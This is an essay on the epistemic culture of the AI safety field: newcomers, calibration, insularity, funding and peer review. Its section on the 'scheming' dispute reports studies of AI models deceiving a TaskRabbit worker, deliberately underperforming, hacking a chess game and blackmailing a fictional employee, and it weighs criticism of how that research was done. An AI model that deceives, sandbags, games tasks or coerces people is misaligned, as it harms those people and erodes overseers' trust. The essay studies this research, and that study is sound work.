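In March's model, members disagree for longer when they learn slowly from the code. Hearing less from one another may also prolong disagreement. Fang, Lee and Schilling (2010), in *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design*, removed the code and divided the organization into small groups whose members learned from better-informed colleagues. A moderate number of links between groups produced the most knowledge, because good ideas stayed in the groups where they started if there were too few links, and everyone came to agree before the groups had developed different ideas if there were too many.

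In a master's thesis, *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation in Bottom-Up Organizational Learning Contexts*, Walker (2018) found roughly the same pattern, except that linking groups too closely did very little damage, while cutting them off completely did a lot. On these results, AI safety would be much worse off split into camps that never talk than with everyone reading the same forum.

Walker also argued that a little individual experimentation is better than turnover. When each belief had a 1% chance of changing at random in each period, organizations coped well with a changing reality without recruiting or training anybody. A 10% chance was usually harmful. However, Walker measured the average knowledge of all members, which turnover lowers by bringing in recruits who know little. March's case for turnover was that it improved the code. The simulated experiments were also safe, because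 a bad belief rarely spread beyond the person who tried it.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman reached a similar conclusion about science in 2007. In his model, scientists choose between an established treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be slightly better. Each scientist tests whichever treatment looks better, then updates their opinion using their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. If early results happen to make the new treatment look bad, everyone may stop testing it and never discover the mistake.

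Zollman compared a community in which every scientist heard from every other with one in which each heard from only two neighbors. The sparsely connected community took longer to agree but was more likely to be right. An unlucky result spread slowly there, so scientists who had not heard about it had time to collect better evidence.

His real-world example was stomach ulcers. Some doctors had suspected that bacteria caused them, but in 1954 a large study by Eddy Palmer found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that bacteria do cause most ulcers. If Palmer's result had been less widely known, more people might have kept looking.

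In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed that limited communication has an advantage only when the problem is hard, with few scientists, little data from each, and two treatments that are almost equally good. In easier cases, full communication was about as reliable and much faster.

The amount of data matters so much because larger trials produce misleading results far less often. Suppose the established treatment cures 50% of patients and the new one cures 55%. In a trial of ten patients, the new treatment has a 26% chance of curing fewer than half. In a trial of 1,000, that chance is below 0.1%, so a sparse network has hardly any misleading results to keep from spreading.

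Zollman himself found another limit in 2010. Scientists who start with strong opinions keep testing different treatments even when they hear everyone's results, and full communication then works better. If stubborn scientists also communicate poorly, their disagreement can last too long. Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja later changed several of the model's assumptions and found that the effect of communication depended heavily on the circumstances.

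A different kind of model supports part of Zollman's conclusion. David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated people searching for solutions to a complex problem and copying one another's successes. According to Chanda and colleagues' summary, networks that spread information efficiently did better in the short run but worse in the long run. Moderately connected networks outperformed both poorly and highly connected ones.

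For AI safety, these results suggest that the case for keeping some researchers apart depends on the question. If many teams can easily repeat an experiment on current models, there is little reason to keep the results from them. Questions about much more capable future models are closer to Zollman's hard cases, because evidence is scarce and one striking result could lead many people to abandon an approach.

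### Applying the model to a research community

March's organization always has 50 members, so the model represents turnover, not growth. A recruit also learns from the code at the same rate, *p*₁, whether one other person has just joined or 40 have. This reasonably describes learning from a book, which any number of people can read, but not learning from an experienced member who points out mistakes. The dilution argument assumes that experienced members have limited time, so the model cannot test it.

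The two could be combined by letting *p*₁ fall as more people join. A large intake would then cause both rapid turnover in the group's composition and slow socialization, the combination in which March found that the code learned least. None of the work in this section includes that simulation, but it might show a threshold, like the one in the arithmetic of dilution, above which growth does more harm than good.

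The model also protects the code from newcomers who know little, because members who are right about fewer dimensions than the code have no influence on it. A research community has no list of correct answers to check people against, so it has to rely on signs such as past forecasts, reputation, seniority or members' votes, all of which can mislead. When Chanda and colleagues let the code learn from every member equally, how quickly members learned made no difference. A community that cannot tell who is better informed may therefore lose the benefit of slow socialization. In Rodan's simulations, an organization that relied only on seniority lost the ability to learn.

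March's members also hold beliefs about facts, while an epistemic culture consists mostly of habits. Habits such as changing one's mind in public affect how readily a community takes up a correction, which the model represents by *p*₂. Calibration affects how well people can tell who is likely to be right. The simulations hold both constant, however many recruits arrive. If newcomers weaken these habits, a community could have useful disagreement and still fail to learn from it. Newcomers could also strengthen them, for example if they come from a profession that scores its forecasts for accuracy.

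Finally, members in the model cannot learn what the code contains without coming to believe it, whereas a real newcomer can study the field's main arguments, explain them well and still think they are wrong. MATS encourages this by advising fellows to "download but don't defer." Fellows who manage it could learn quickly without giving up their disagreements, and the trade-off at the center of March's model would be much weaker for them. The trade-off would return if they found that mentors and employers preferred people who agreed.

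## How newcomers compare with established members in calibration and dissent

People who fear dilution usually assume that newcomers are worse calibrated than established members, while people who welcome newcomers assume that they are more willing to disagree. March built versions of both assumptions into his model, in which recruits know less than the people they replace but hold different beliefs.

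Nobody appears to have tested either assumption on people entering AI safety. The closest evidence comes from forecasting contests, surveys of LessWrong readers, and laboratory experiments on small groups.

### Calibration in the LessWrong surveys

Volunteers have surveyed LessWrong's readers in most years since 2009. In 2011 the organizer asked respondents when Isaac Newton published his *Principia*, and how likely they thought their answer was to be close enough to count. On average they gave themselves a 34% chance, and 42% were right, so the group was slightly underconfident.

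The 2012 question was what year Thomas Bayes was born, to within 20 years. Average confidence was again 34%, but only about 16% of respondents were right. Even among those who were about 50% sure, only 17% were right.

The organizer hoped that casual readers had lowered the result, so he looked separately at about 210 people who had been in the community for at least two years and had at least 100 karma, the forum's total of votes on a member's posts and comments. He reported that this group had done just as badly, but published no exact figures for it.

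A community is unlikely to go from slight underconfidence to severe overconfidence in one year, and the organizer estimated that only about 300 of the 1,200 respondents were new. The survey questions explain the change better. A commenter on *2012 survey results* pointed out that even the first-quartile answer for Bayes's birth year was almost a decade too late, which suggests that many people had made the same mistake. Bayes's famous essay was published posthumously, in a year when he would have been 62. Someone who knew roughly when it appeared but assumed he was in his thirties at the time would have guessed a birth year decades too late.

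A thousand answers to one question are much weaker evidence than they seem, because the question can mislead everyone in the same way. Respondents to a later survey with several questions were badly underconfident on the easy ones and badly overconfident on the hard ones. On one hard question, people who said they were 100% sure were right 44% of the time.

A more recent comparison by tenure uses six forecasts from the 2023 survey. Respondents had to give the probability that OpenAI would release GPT-5 before the end of 2024, for example, and that they had guessed the weight of a Mars rover to within 10%. The analyst gave each person a Brier score, which is the average of

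(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

| Group | People | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who answered all six questions | 80 | 0.213 |
| More than five years in the community | 39 | 0.202 |
| Everyone else | 41 | 0.224 |
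| Read all or nearly all of the sequences | 35 | 0.212 |
| Attend meetups regularly | 12 | 0.214 |
| Someone who always answers 50% | – | 0.250 |

The veterans did slightly better than everyone else. But individual scores varied so much that a gap this large would appear about one time in five even if tenure made no difference. The person with the best score had been in the community for less than two years and had read under a quarter of the sequences, while the person with the worst had read nearly all of them.

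All 80 people also forecast the same few events, so one surprise could decide which group looked better. The average respondent to the survey gave GPT-5 a 56% chance of release by the end of 2024, but OpenAI released it in August 2025. A group slightly more skeptical about that date would have scored better, regardless of its general skill.

Brier scores, where lower is better, reward knowledge as well as calibration. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated and averages 0.21, while someone who knew which days would be wet could score close to zero. If veterans have a real advantage, it may come from knowing more about AI or politics rather than from better calibration.

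The people in these samples also chose to take part. The comparison includes only 80 of the 558 respondents from 2023, partly because one of the six questions applied only to people who had reported an IQ score. In the 2024 survey, 26 of the 257 people who gave their tenure had been in the community for a year or less. Only 24% of respondents to that survey firmly considered themselves members of the AI alignment community. The surveys also miss newcomers who disliked the forum and left.

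The claim that newcomers to AI safety are worse calibrated than veterans is untested. The *2025 unofficial lw community census request for comments* lists more calibration and forecasting questions among its likely additions. These would help if enough newcomers answered them and the census organizer published the results by tenure. A training program could test the claim better by asking every new fellow and mentor to make the same 50 forecasts.

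### Reasoning puzzles

The best evidence that newcomers reason less well comes from another part of the 2012 survey. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clear thinking, contributed five questions adapted from psychology experiments. About 1,100 people answered at least one. The analyst ranked respondents by their involvement in LessWrong, combining their tenure, karma, reading of the sequences, use of the site and attendance at meetups.

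In one puzzle, Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, though most people say it is impossible to tell. If Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her.

Another puzzle concerns two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15. The smaller one will have more days on which over 60% of the babies are girls, because small samples vary more.

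| Question | Less biased answers in an earlier study | Least involved third of respondents | Most involved third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, Anne and George | 13% | 31% | 58% |
| Two hospitals | 22% | 75% | 93% |
| $75 in 60 days or $55 today | about 47% | 90% | 93% |
| Choosing between drugs, with a decoy option | – | 44% | 57% |

The fifth question tested anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence a later estimate. Respondents got a random number and then estimated the height of the tallest redwood. The number influenced them less than in earlier studies, but involvement made no clear difference.

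On three of the five questions, the most involved members did clearly better, and the gaps barely shrank when the analyst adjusted for scores on intelligence and college admission tests. The least involved members still did much better than the students in the earlier studies, so a typical newcomer to LessWrong in 2012 reasoned fairly carefully.

Experience on the forum may have improved people's reasoning, or people who already reasoned well may have been more likely to stay. Regular readers may also have seen similar puzzles before, as one commenter suspected. Another commenter had met people through LessWrong who would probably do very well on such a test but fooled themselves about their own lives. Each part of the involvement measure correlated at about 0.2 with the share of less biased answers, so tenure alone explained only about 4% of the variation.

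A small test in the 2024 survey had mixed results. Some respondents estimated the chances of two political events separately, and others estimated the chance that both would happen. The chance of both can't be higher than the chance of either one, but people often estimate it as higher when a detailed story sounds plausible. Respondents who had been in the community for over five years gave the less likely event an average of 17%, but gave 22% to both happening. Those who had read nearly all of the sequences gave 23% and 19%, which is consistent. Both gaps could be due to chance.

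### Insiders and outsiders in a forecasting contest

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the tournament was partly a comparison of insiders with outsiders.

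The participants spent months making forecasts, reading one another's reasons and trying to persuade one another. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. In a follow-up project, the institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics debate for eight weeks. The worried group finished at about 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the skeptics at about 0.1%.

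These projects came close to testing Trammell's account of lost listeners, since the institute paid capable people to keep studying arguments they might otherwise have dropped. Many were still not convinced. However, the institute had chosen the skeptics in the follow-up for their skepticism, so they were far from a random group.

Forecasts about distant dates such as 2100 can't be scored yet, so the organizers used "reciprocal scoring" for these questions, which rewards participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives people a reason to think carefully about questions whose answers aren't yet known, but it can also reward them for making the same mistakes as their colleagues.

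Forecasts about the near future are easier to check, and in 2025 the institute checked those that had come due, including forecasts about AI's performance on three sets of test questions and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. AI systems reached a gold-medal score at the Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of this by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%.

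Both groups underestimated AI, but the outsiders did so by more. The Brier score makes the difference on the Olympiad question look small, at 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. But the experts had considered the actual result 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters had, so that result should raise our trust in the experts' view relative to the superforecasters' by the same factor.

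That is evidence from one event, and the other three AI results aren't independent of it. A forecaster who expected slow AI progress would probably have missed all four, much as LessWrong readers who misdated Bayes's career all made the same error. Across all resolved questions, the institute found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Both groups also overestimated progress in some climate technologies, such as green hydrogen. Accuracy so far had no clear relationship with how likely people thought a catastrophe was.

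So an outsider with an excellent forecasting record can still be badly wrong about AI, probably because they know less about it. This makes it less likely that good general reasoners could correct the field as soon as they arrive. It is weaker evidence about dilution, because the experts came from several fields and the institute did not compare new AI safety researchers with experienced ones.

In 2025 the institute also began a regular survey of more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy specialists. In the first rounds, the four groups gave broadly similar forecasts about AI. The superforecasters usually expected slower progress when they differed from these groups.

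### Whether newcomers hold different beliefs

The LessWrong surveys also show some differences of opinion by tenure. In both 2011 and 2012, people who had been in the community longer were more likely to accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky had defended in the sequences. They may have learned this belief from the community (socialization), or readers who disagreed may have lost interest and left (evaporative cooling). Surveys would have to follow the same people over several years to distinguish these explanations.

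Newcomers were sometimes less skeptical than established members. One analysis compared their views on cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. It covered 93 people who had joined within the previous six months and had no karma, and 134 who had been members for over two years and had more than 1,000 karma points. On average, the newcomers gave cryonics a 21% chance of working, while the veterans gave it 15%. However, 13% of the veterans had signed up for it, and none of the newcomers had.

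The analyst, who later stopped endorsing the piece, thought this showed that veterans were better at acting on unlikely but important ideas. Commenters suggested that veterans might be copying their friends, or might just be older and richer.

A reader then divided the veterans by whether they wanted to sign up for cryonics. Those who did not want to gave it less than a 1% chance on average, while those who wanted to but had not yet gave it 32%. The veterans disagreed with one another far more than the average veteran disagreed with the average newcomer. At least on this subject, the community had plenty of disagreement before any newcomers arrived.

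### Naive and deferential newcomers

A commenter on MATS's 2023 reply to its critics noticed that the critics wanted newcomers to be less naive but also less deferential. The commenter thought newcomers become naive partly because they defer too little to experts and learn from equally inexperienced peers instead. If so, teaching them to question experts could make them more naive. The commenter preferred that newcomers start by deferring, and wanted more mentors willing to teach.

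MATS said that a program has to prevent two failures. The field fills with overconfident beginners who repeat old mistakes if nobody learns what the experts think, and nobody tests the field's assumptions if everyone accepts the experts' view. MATS relied on selection to prevent the first failure and on debate among fellows to prevent the second.

A simple calculation shows why one level of deference may not suit both the newcomer and the field. Suppose an expert's estimate of some quantity is typically off by 1 unit, a newcomer's is off by 2, and their errors are unrelated. A newcomer who gives the expert's estimate a weight of *w* will typically be off by

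√(*w*² + 4(1 − *w*)²).

This is smallest when *w* is 80%. If 100 newcomers all do this and the field averages their answers, their own errors mostly cancel out, but every answer contains the same expert's error.

| Weight on the expert | Typical error of one newcomer | Error of the average, if newcomers' mistakes are unrelated | Error of the average, if newcomers partly share a misconception |
|---|---|---|---|
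| 0% | 2.00 | 0.20 | 1.42 |
| 50% | 1.12 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If newcomers' mistakes are unrelated, deferring makes each of them more accurate but quadruples the error of their average, from 0.20 to 0.80. The last column shows the case where half of the variance in their estimates comes from a shared misconception. Averaging cannot remove it, so substantial deference helps the group too. Whether more deference would help a field depends on whether its newcomers make different mistakes, which nobody seems to have measured in AI safety.

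Newcomers could avoid some of this conflict by writing down one estimate before hearing the expert's and a revised one after. The field could average the first estimates, while each newcomer benefited from acting on their revised one. This works only if newcomers have not absorbed the expert's view before they give their first estimate.

Many people who apply to MATS were probably already involved in the AI safety or effective altruism communities. MATS asked people interested in its summer 2023 program how they had heard about it, and concluded from the 381 responses that its fellows generally came from those communities. However, the responses came from an interest form, and many of the people who filled it in never took part in the program. MATS also advertised mainly within those communities, so the result is unsurprising.

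That year MATS also tried a post on Twitter (now X) and a mention on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. It expected these efforts to lower the quality of applicants somewhat, but had not seen a large influx from them when it described them. By the time MATS replied to Wentworth, posts on X were bringing in more applicants than student groups were.

About a tenth of MATS fellows were postdoctoral researchers, and MATS wanted more. Senior newcomers may be the best placed to challenge the field, but MATS admitted that its advertising relied on the AI safety community to reach senior people, and that the community did not seem to be reaching them well.

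### When groups listen to newcomers

A newcomer who disagrees still has to persuade someone. In a 2004 experiment, the psychologists Hoon-Seok Choi and John Levine had three-person student teams do a simulated air-surveillance task. Some teams chose their own strategy, and others had to use an assigned one. After the first round, the experimenters told each team that it had succeeded or failed, then replaced one member with a newcomer who was secretly their accomplice and proposed a different strategy.

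Teams were more receptive to the newcomer's idea if they had not chosen the original strategy themselves, and if that strategy had failed. AI safety researchers may therefore be hard to persuade, because many chose their own research agendas and may have to wait years to find out whether an agenda has failed. Newcomers might have more influence after a clear public failure, such as a badly wrong forecast.

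A newcomer's influence also depends on whether the group sees them as one of its own. Aimee Kane, Linda Argote and Levine had groups make paper sailboats on a small production line, then moved a member from one group to another. Some of these newcomers knew a better method than their new group's. Groups were more likely to adopt it when the experimenters had encouraged everyone to think of themselves as part of one larger team. This suggests that an AI safety researcher who has read the Sequences would get a better hearing than an equally good critic who has not.

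Outsiders can also improve a group's thinking without winning the argument. In 2009 Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale asked fraternity and sorority members to solve a murder mystery. Three people from the same house began discussing the suspects, and after five minutes a fourth joined them, either from their house or from a different one. Groups joined by an outsider named the right suspect 60% of the time, compared with 29% for the other groups.

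The improvement seems to have come from existing members who agreed with the outsider and disagreed with their friends. This was awkward, so they worked harder to understand why opinions differed. The outsiders did not bring better ideas themselves. Despite the improvement, the groups with outsiders were less confident in their answers and thought their discussions had gone less well.

If the same thing happens in AI safety, veterans could feel that discussion was getting worse while its conclusions were getting better. Their complaints about newcomers would then be poor evidence of decline. But the experiment involved only a few dozen groups of each kind, so the true benefit could be much smaller. In each group, one newcomer joined three established members, and the group had all the clues it needed to find the answer. The experiment therefore didn't test what happens when half the group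 is new, or when newcomers lack knowledge that takes years to acquire.

Newcomers may find it easier to speak up if they arrive together. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several others, secretly working for him, had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the wrong answer about a third of the time, but only about a quarter as often when one other person gave the right answer. A new fellow who doubts a mentor's assumption might likewise be more willing to say so after hearing another fellow express the same doubt. Newcomers in a cohort are more likely to hear that than people hired one at a time, though they can also pick up one another's mistakes.

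LessWrong readers believe they are fairly good at resisting social pressure. In the 2024 survey, 36% said they were very comfortable speaking the truth against it, and 14% said they were not comfortable at all. Only 21% said they were very comfortable with calibration, and the organizer found it hard to believe that this was the lower number. People who conform without noticing would also rate themselves highly. *2025 unofficial lw community census request for comments* lists Asch's conformity experiment as a possible test, and a version of it could show whether newcomers or veterans are more likely to go along with a wrong answer.

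## How closed AI safety research is to outside criticism

Newcomers can open up a group only if it was insular before they arrived, meaning that its members mostly read, cite, hire and review one another. A group can be insular in some of these ways and open in others, for example if it hires widely but has the same few people review everyone's work. Nobody appears to have measured all of these habits in AI safety, or tracked any of them over time. The evidence comes from partial studies, each with its own weaknesses.

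### Who writes papers with whom

The largest study, Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, uses co-authorship to compare AI safety with AI ethics, a neighboring field that studies harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to pick out papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They classified these people by the keywords in their papers, then mapped collaborations among the 4,564 who had written at least two.

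In a study of co-authorship among AI safety and AI ethics researchers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. If everyone had chosen co-authors at random, roughly 51% would have. The published figures imply that safety authors account for about 55% of the ties and ethics authors for 45%, and 0.55² + 0.45² is roughly 0.51.

| Measure | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborations within one community | 83.1% | about 51% |
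| Safety–ethics pairs linked by five or fewer steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest paths between the fields that run through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |

The last row weakens the study's claim that just 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. The detailed results cover authors rather than papers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% of authors still carried 86.4% of the paths. A few people in this network have very many co-authors, so they would link almost any two groups. The concentration is therefore weak evidence about safety and ethics in particular.

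The 83.1% figure may also leave out many of the people most likely to connect safety and ethics. More than half of the authors in the network had used keywords from both fields. The percentages for the separate communities (73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics) match the overall figure exactly if the calculation excluded these mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side.

The study covers only conference papers, so it misses LessWrong posts and company reports, which probably get less outside scrutiny. Its safety group may also include people who work on the reliability of AI systems and have never read LessWrong. The study leaves out authors with only one paper, who made up 78% of all authors and presumably included most newcomers. The number of papers rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, but Roytburg and Miller do not report how the share of collaborations within each community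 changed. Their results show that the two fields are separate, but not whether growth widened or narrowed the gap.

### How the community forms and what its members say about it

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the community keeps itself together. They examined four areas where members form and spread their beliefs: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and threats to human survival have merged into one community, and that its recruitment and research strengthen each other.

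They give the example of a hypothetical computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about the future of AI. The student then takes a job at an AI company and keeps reading research on the same forums. At every stage, the people who teach the student, give career advice and discuss new results belong to the same circle.

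Insularity could plausibly survive growth this way, because each new member arrives by a route that older members built. But Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe one community in depth and did not compare it with others. Physics students also learn from shared textbooks, take advice from physicists and submit their work to physicists. Without a comparison, it is hard to tell which of these habits are unusual for a research field.

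Ahmed has since studied how the community's ideas reach journalists and officials. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she estimates that about a fifth of the people on TIME magazine's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI come from AI safety. She worries that readers will mistake their views for expert consensus. If she is right, growth has given the community more influence over outsiders but hasn't necessarily made it more responsive to them.

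Some of the field's own experts share this concern. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes the AI safety community had made. Eight said it was too insular. Two of them thought it had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics, and two wanted more contact with universities. Others complained that computer scientists ignored the social sciences, or that jargon put outsiders off. Four respondents said community members did not think enough for themselves. One of the four, Ole Jorgensen, suspected there were "lots of people deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring".

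Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of the protest group PauseAI, suspected the insularity was deliberate. She remembered people in AI safety lamenting that too many stupid or irrational newcomers were arriving and that the field had become less fun. On her account, the fear that newcomers will dilute the field helps keep it closed.

McLean also found more disagreement than expected. Seven respondents accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which a misaligned AI takes over the world, while two explicitly rejected it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble current language models, and four expected something quite different. Three opposed campaigning for a pause in AI development, and one supported it. With this much open disagreement, the field doesn't look like a clear case of groupthink.

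However, McLean chose people partly for the diversity of their opinions, so some disagreement was guaranteed. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, although several respondents criticized it. Everyone in the sample accepted, at least to some extent, that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The people in Trammell's account who stopped listening after the first weak argument would not have become AI safety experts, so McLean could not have interviewed them. Disagreement about details can therefore be common in a group that rarely meets anyone who rejects its starting point.

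The count of eight is also hard to interpret because McLean did not ask everyone about insularity. The other nine may have agreed, disagreed or never thought about it. A community whose experts readily call it insular is at least willing to hear that criticism from its own members.

### The dispute over "scheming"

A dispute that began in July 2025 illustrates how insularity might affect research. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies of "scheming", in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals its makers did not intend. They thought the danger was worth taking seriously but that the evidence for it in existing models was weak, and they compared the research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

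Attempts to teach chimpanzees sign language had looked promising. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". But researchers who had raised the animals almost as their own children picked out the most impressive moments and didn't check how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. After he published his results, funders withdrew their money.

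Summerfield and colleagues criticized research on scheming for relying on anecdotes, lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing results in exaggerated language. One famous anecdote is that GPT-4 deceived a worker on TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

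Their other examples concern what the experiments could show. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers to certain questions, and the models did. This may show only that models follow instructions. Another study reported how often models hacked a chess game to avoid losing, but it counted some unexpected moves as hacks, which would make a bad move look like scheming.

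The paper connects these faults to the tight-knit community that produced the research. It says that a "small set of overlapping authors" wrote most of the studies, and that these authors were at risk of groupthink and of seeing what they feared because they already expected very powerful AI soon. As far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the main studies they cited had yet passed formal peer review.

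This part of the critique has less support than the rest. The paper does not count the authors or compare their work with similar studies by outsiders. A better test would be to give safety researchers and psychologists outside the field the same transcripts, with the model and study names removed, and see whether the safety researchers found more scheming.

Researchers in the field accepted some of the criticism. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had worked on several of the studies, welcomed the paper and agreed that claims about how often models misbehave need proper controls. He thought controls mattered less in stress tests, where a single failure disproves the claim that a model always follows its rules. He also defended words such as "pretending" as accurate and easier for readers to understand.

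Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports other replies. Ryan Greenblatt felt that critics were lumping his work in with weaker studies, even though Summerfield and colleagues had credited it with a strong control condition. Sören Mindermann, an author of a study in which models blackmailed a fictional employee, thought the criticisms applied more selectively than a quick reading would suggest. In June, before the critique appeared, that study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, had said the team deliberately closed off harmless options to create a shocking demonstration. That is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but it reveals little about how models usually behave.

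Some outsiders used the paper for their own purposes. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said it showed that such tests were "designed to grab headlines". Summerfield and colleagues had said nothing about a plan to deceive, and had called for better research because they took the risks seriously. Responses like this give anxious researchers in the field a reason to distrust outside criticism, even when it is good.

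It is also unclear whether insularity caused the faults. Harry Mayne, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, and his colleagues reviewed 445 tests of AI systems in many subjects. They found that papers often failed to define what they measured and claimed more than their evidence supported. If AI researchers in general make these mistakes, a less insular safety field might make them too. Mindermann wished that machine learning researchers as a whole had more training in experimental design.

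The critique's origin fits the view that newcomers refresh a field, provided they bring skills it lacks. Summerfield and colleagues worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 whose researchers include cognitive and social scientists. People with this training were well placed to notice missing controls, and they had an audience in the field because they worked on its problems. The ape research fits the view less neatly, because Terrace was an enthusiast who corrected the field, and himself, by keeping better records.

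The criticism has had at least some effect on later work. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts that some experiments produced anecdotes instead of testing hypotheses. It adds that experiments cannot show how common scheming is in the real world, and looks for reported incidents from outside the laboratory.

### Funding, self-publication and peer review

Researchers may also avoid challenging people whose money or approval they need. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving alone had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, and that a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism funds many training programs. The evaluator METR has hired people from leading AI companies, Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. Many researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have close friends or partners at the organizations they study or work with.

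A researcher who thinks the field's main funder is wrong therefore has few other places to apply. But shared funding doesn't prove that people tailor their conclusions to suit donors. A record of good proposals that funders rejected for disagreeing with them would be stronger evidence, and nobody seems to have collected one. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, but that did not stop Transformer from criticizing this arrangement in its article, which discloses the connection.

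Many researchers also publish their work without going through a journal or conference. When David Krueger asked some who worked outside universities why, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy. The first answer is close to a description of an insular group. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave the better reason that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields.

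The Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits authors only after they have earned significant trust from existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. This probably keeps out a lot of poor writing, but it also lets the people who hold the current views decide who may challenge them there. Researchers inside AI companies face a different pressure. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its dangers.

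Peer review would not necessarily fix these problems. In computer science it is unpaid and slow, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews, which a leading machine learning conference has publicly condemned. AI safety researchers who skip peer review may lose less than researchers in other sciences would. People arguing at length under a LessWrong post could even find more errors than two tired reviewers. But most of them will be regular LessWrong readers, whereas a conference might assign the paper to somebody who has never heard of the author.

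Some of the newest evidence on how often other people check AI safety results comes from a pilot for a larger study. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers.

| Practice | Papers with it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risk | 9 |
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 |
| Adequate disclosure of materials and methods | 1 |
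| Complete reporting of results | 1 |
| Independent check of the central claim | 0 |

The sample has only ten papers, and Navaie alone scored them. Even if a fifth of all alignment papers had an independent check, a random sample of ten would contain none of those about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Navaie also did not score a comparison group, and independent replications are uncommon in mainstream AI research too.

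Still, the contrast between nine and zero fits the community's norms. LessWrong teaches people to state their doubts, which an author can do alone. An independent check requires someone else to spend weeks on the result, usually for little credit. A separate audit of eight papers, also by Navaie, found almost no attempts to quantify the remaining uncertainty, so even the discussion of limitations may not be very thorough.

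### Reliance on the same AI models

Researchers who never meet could still come to think alike if they all ask the same AI models to summarize papers, suggest projects and criticize drafts. Nobody appears to have tested this in AI safety, but related evidence exists elsewhere.

In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Readers gave higher ratings to stories by people who had received ideas from a language model, but those stories were more similar to one another. In 2026 Qianyue Hao and colleagues published an analysis of 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published more and received more citations, while the range of topics scientists studied shrank by about 5%. The study included older kinds of machine learning, and it measured the range of subjects rather than opinions. Scientists may simply have moved toward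 subjects with plenty of data.

In the earlier example of deference, newcomers each gave an expert 80% weight, and their average was off by 0.8. If they relied as heavily on one equally accurate AI model, their average would be off by the same amount. If they split evenly among four such models with unrelated errors, the error would fall to about 0.4. But models probably share many errors. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

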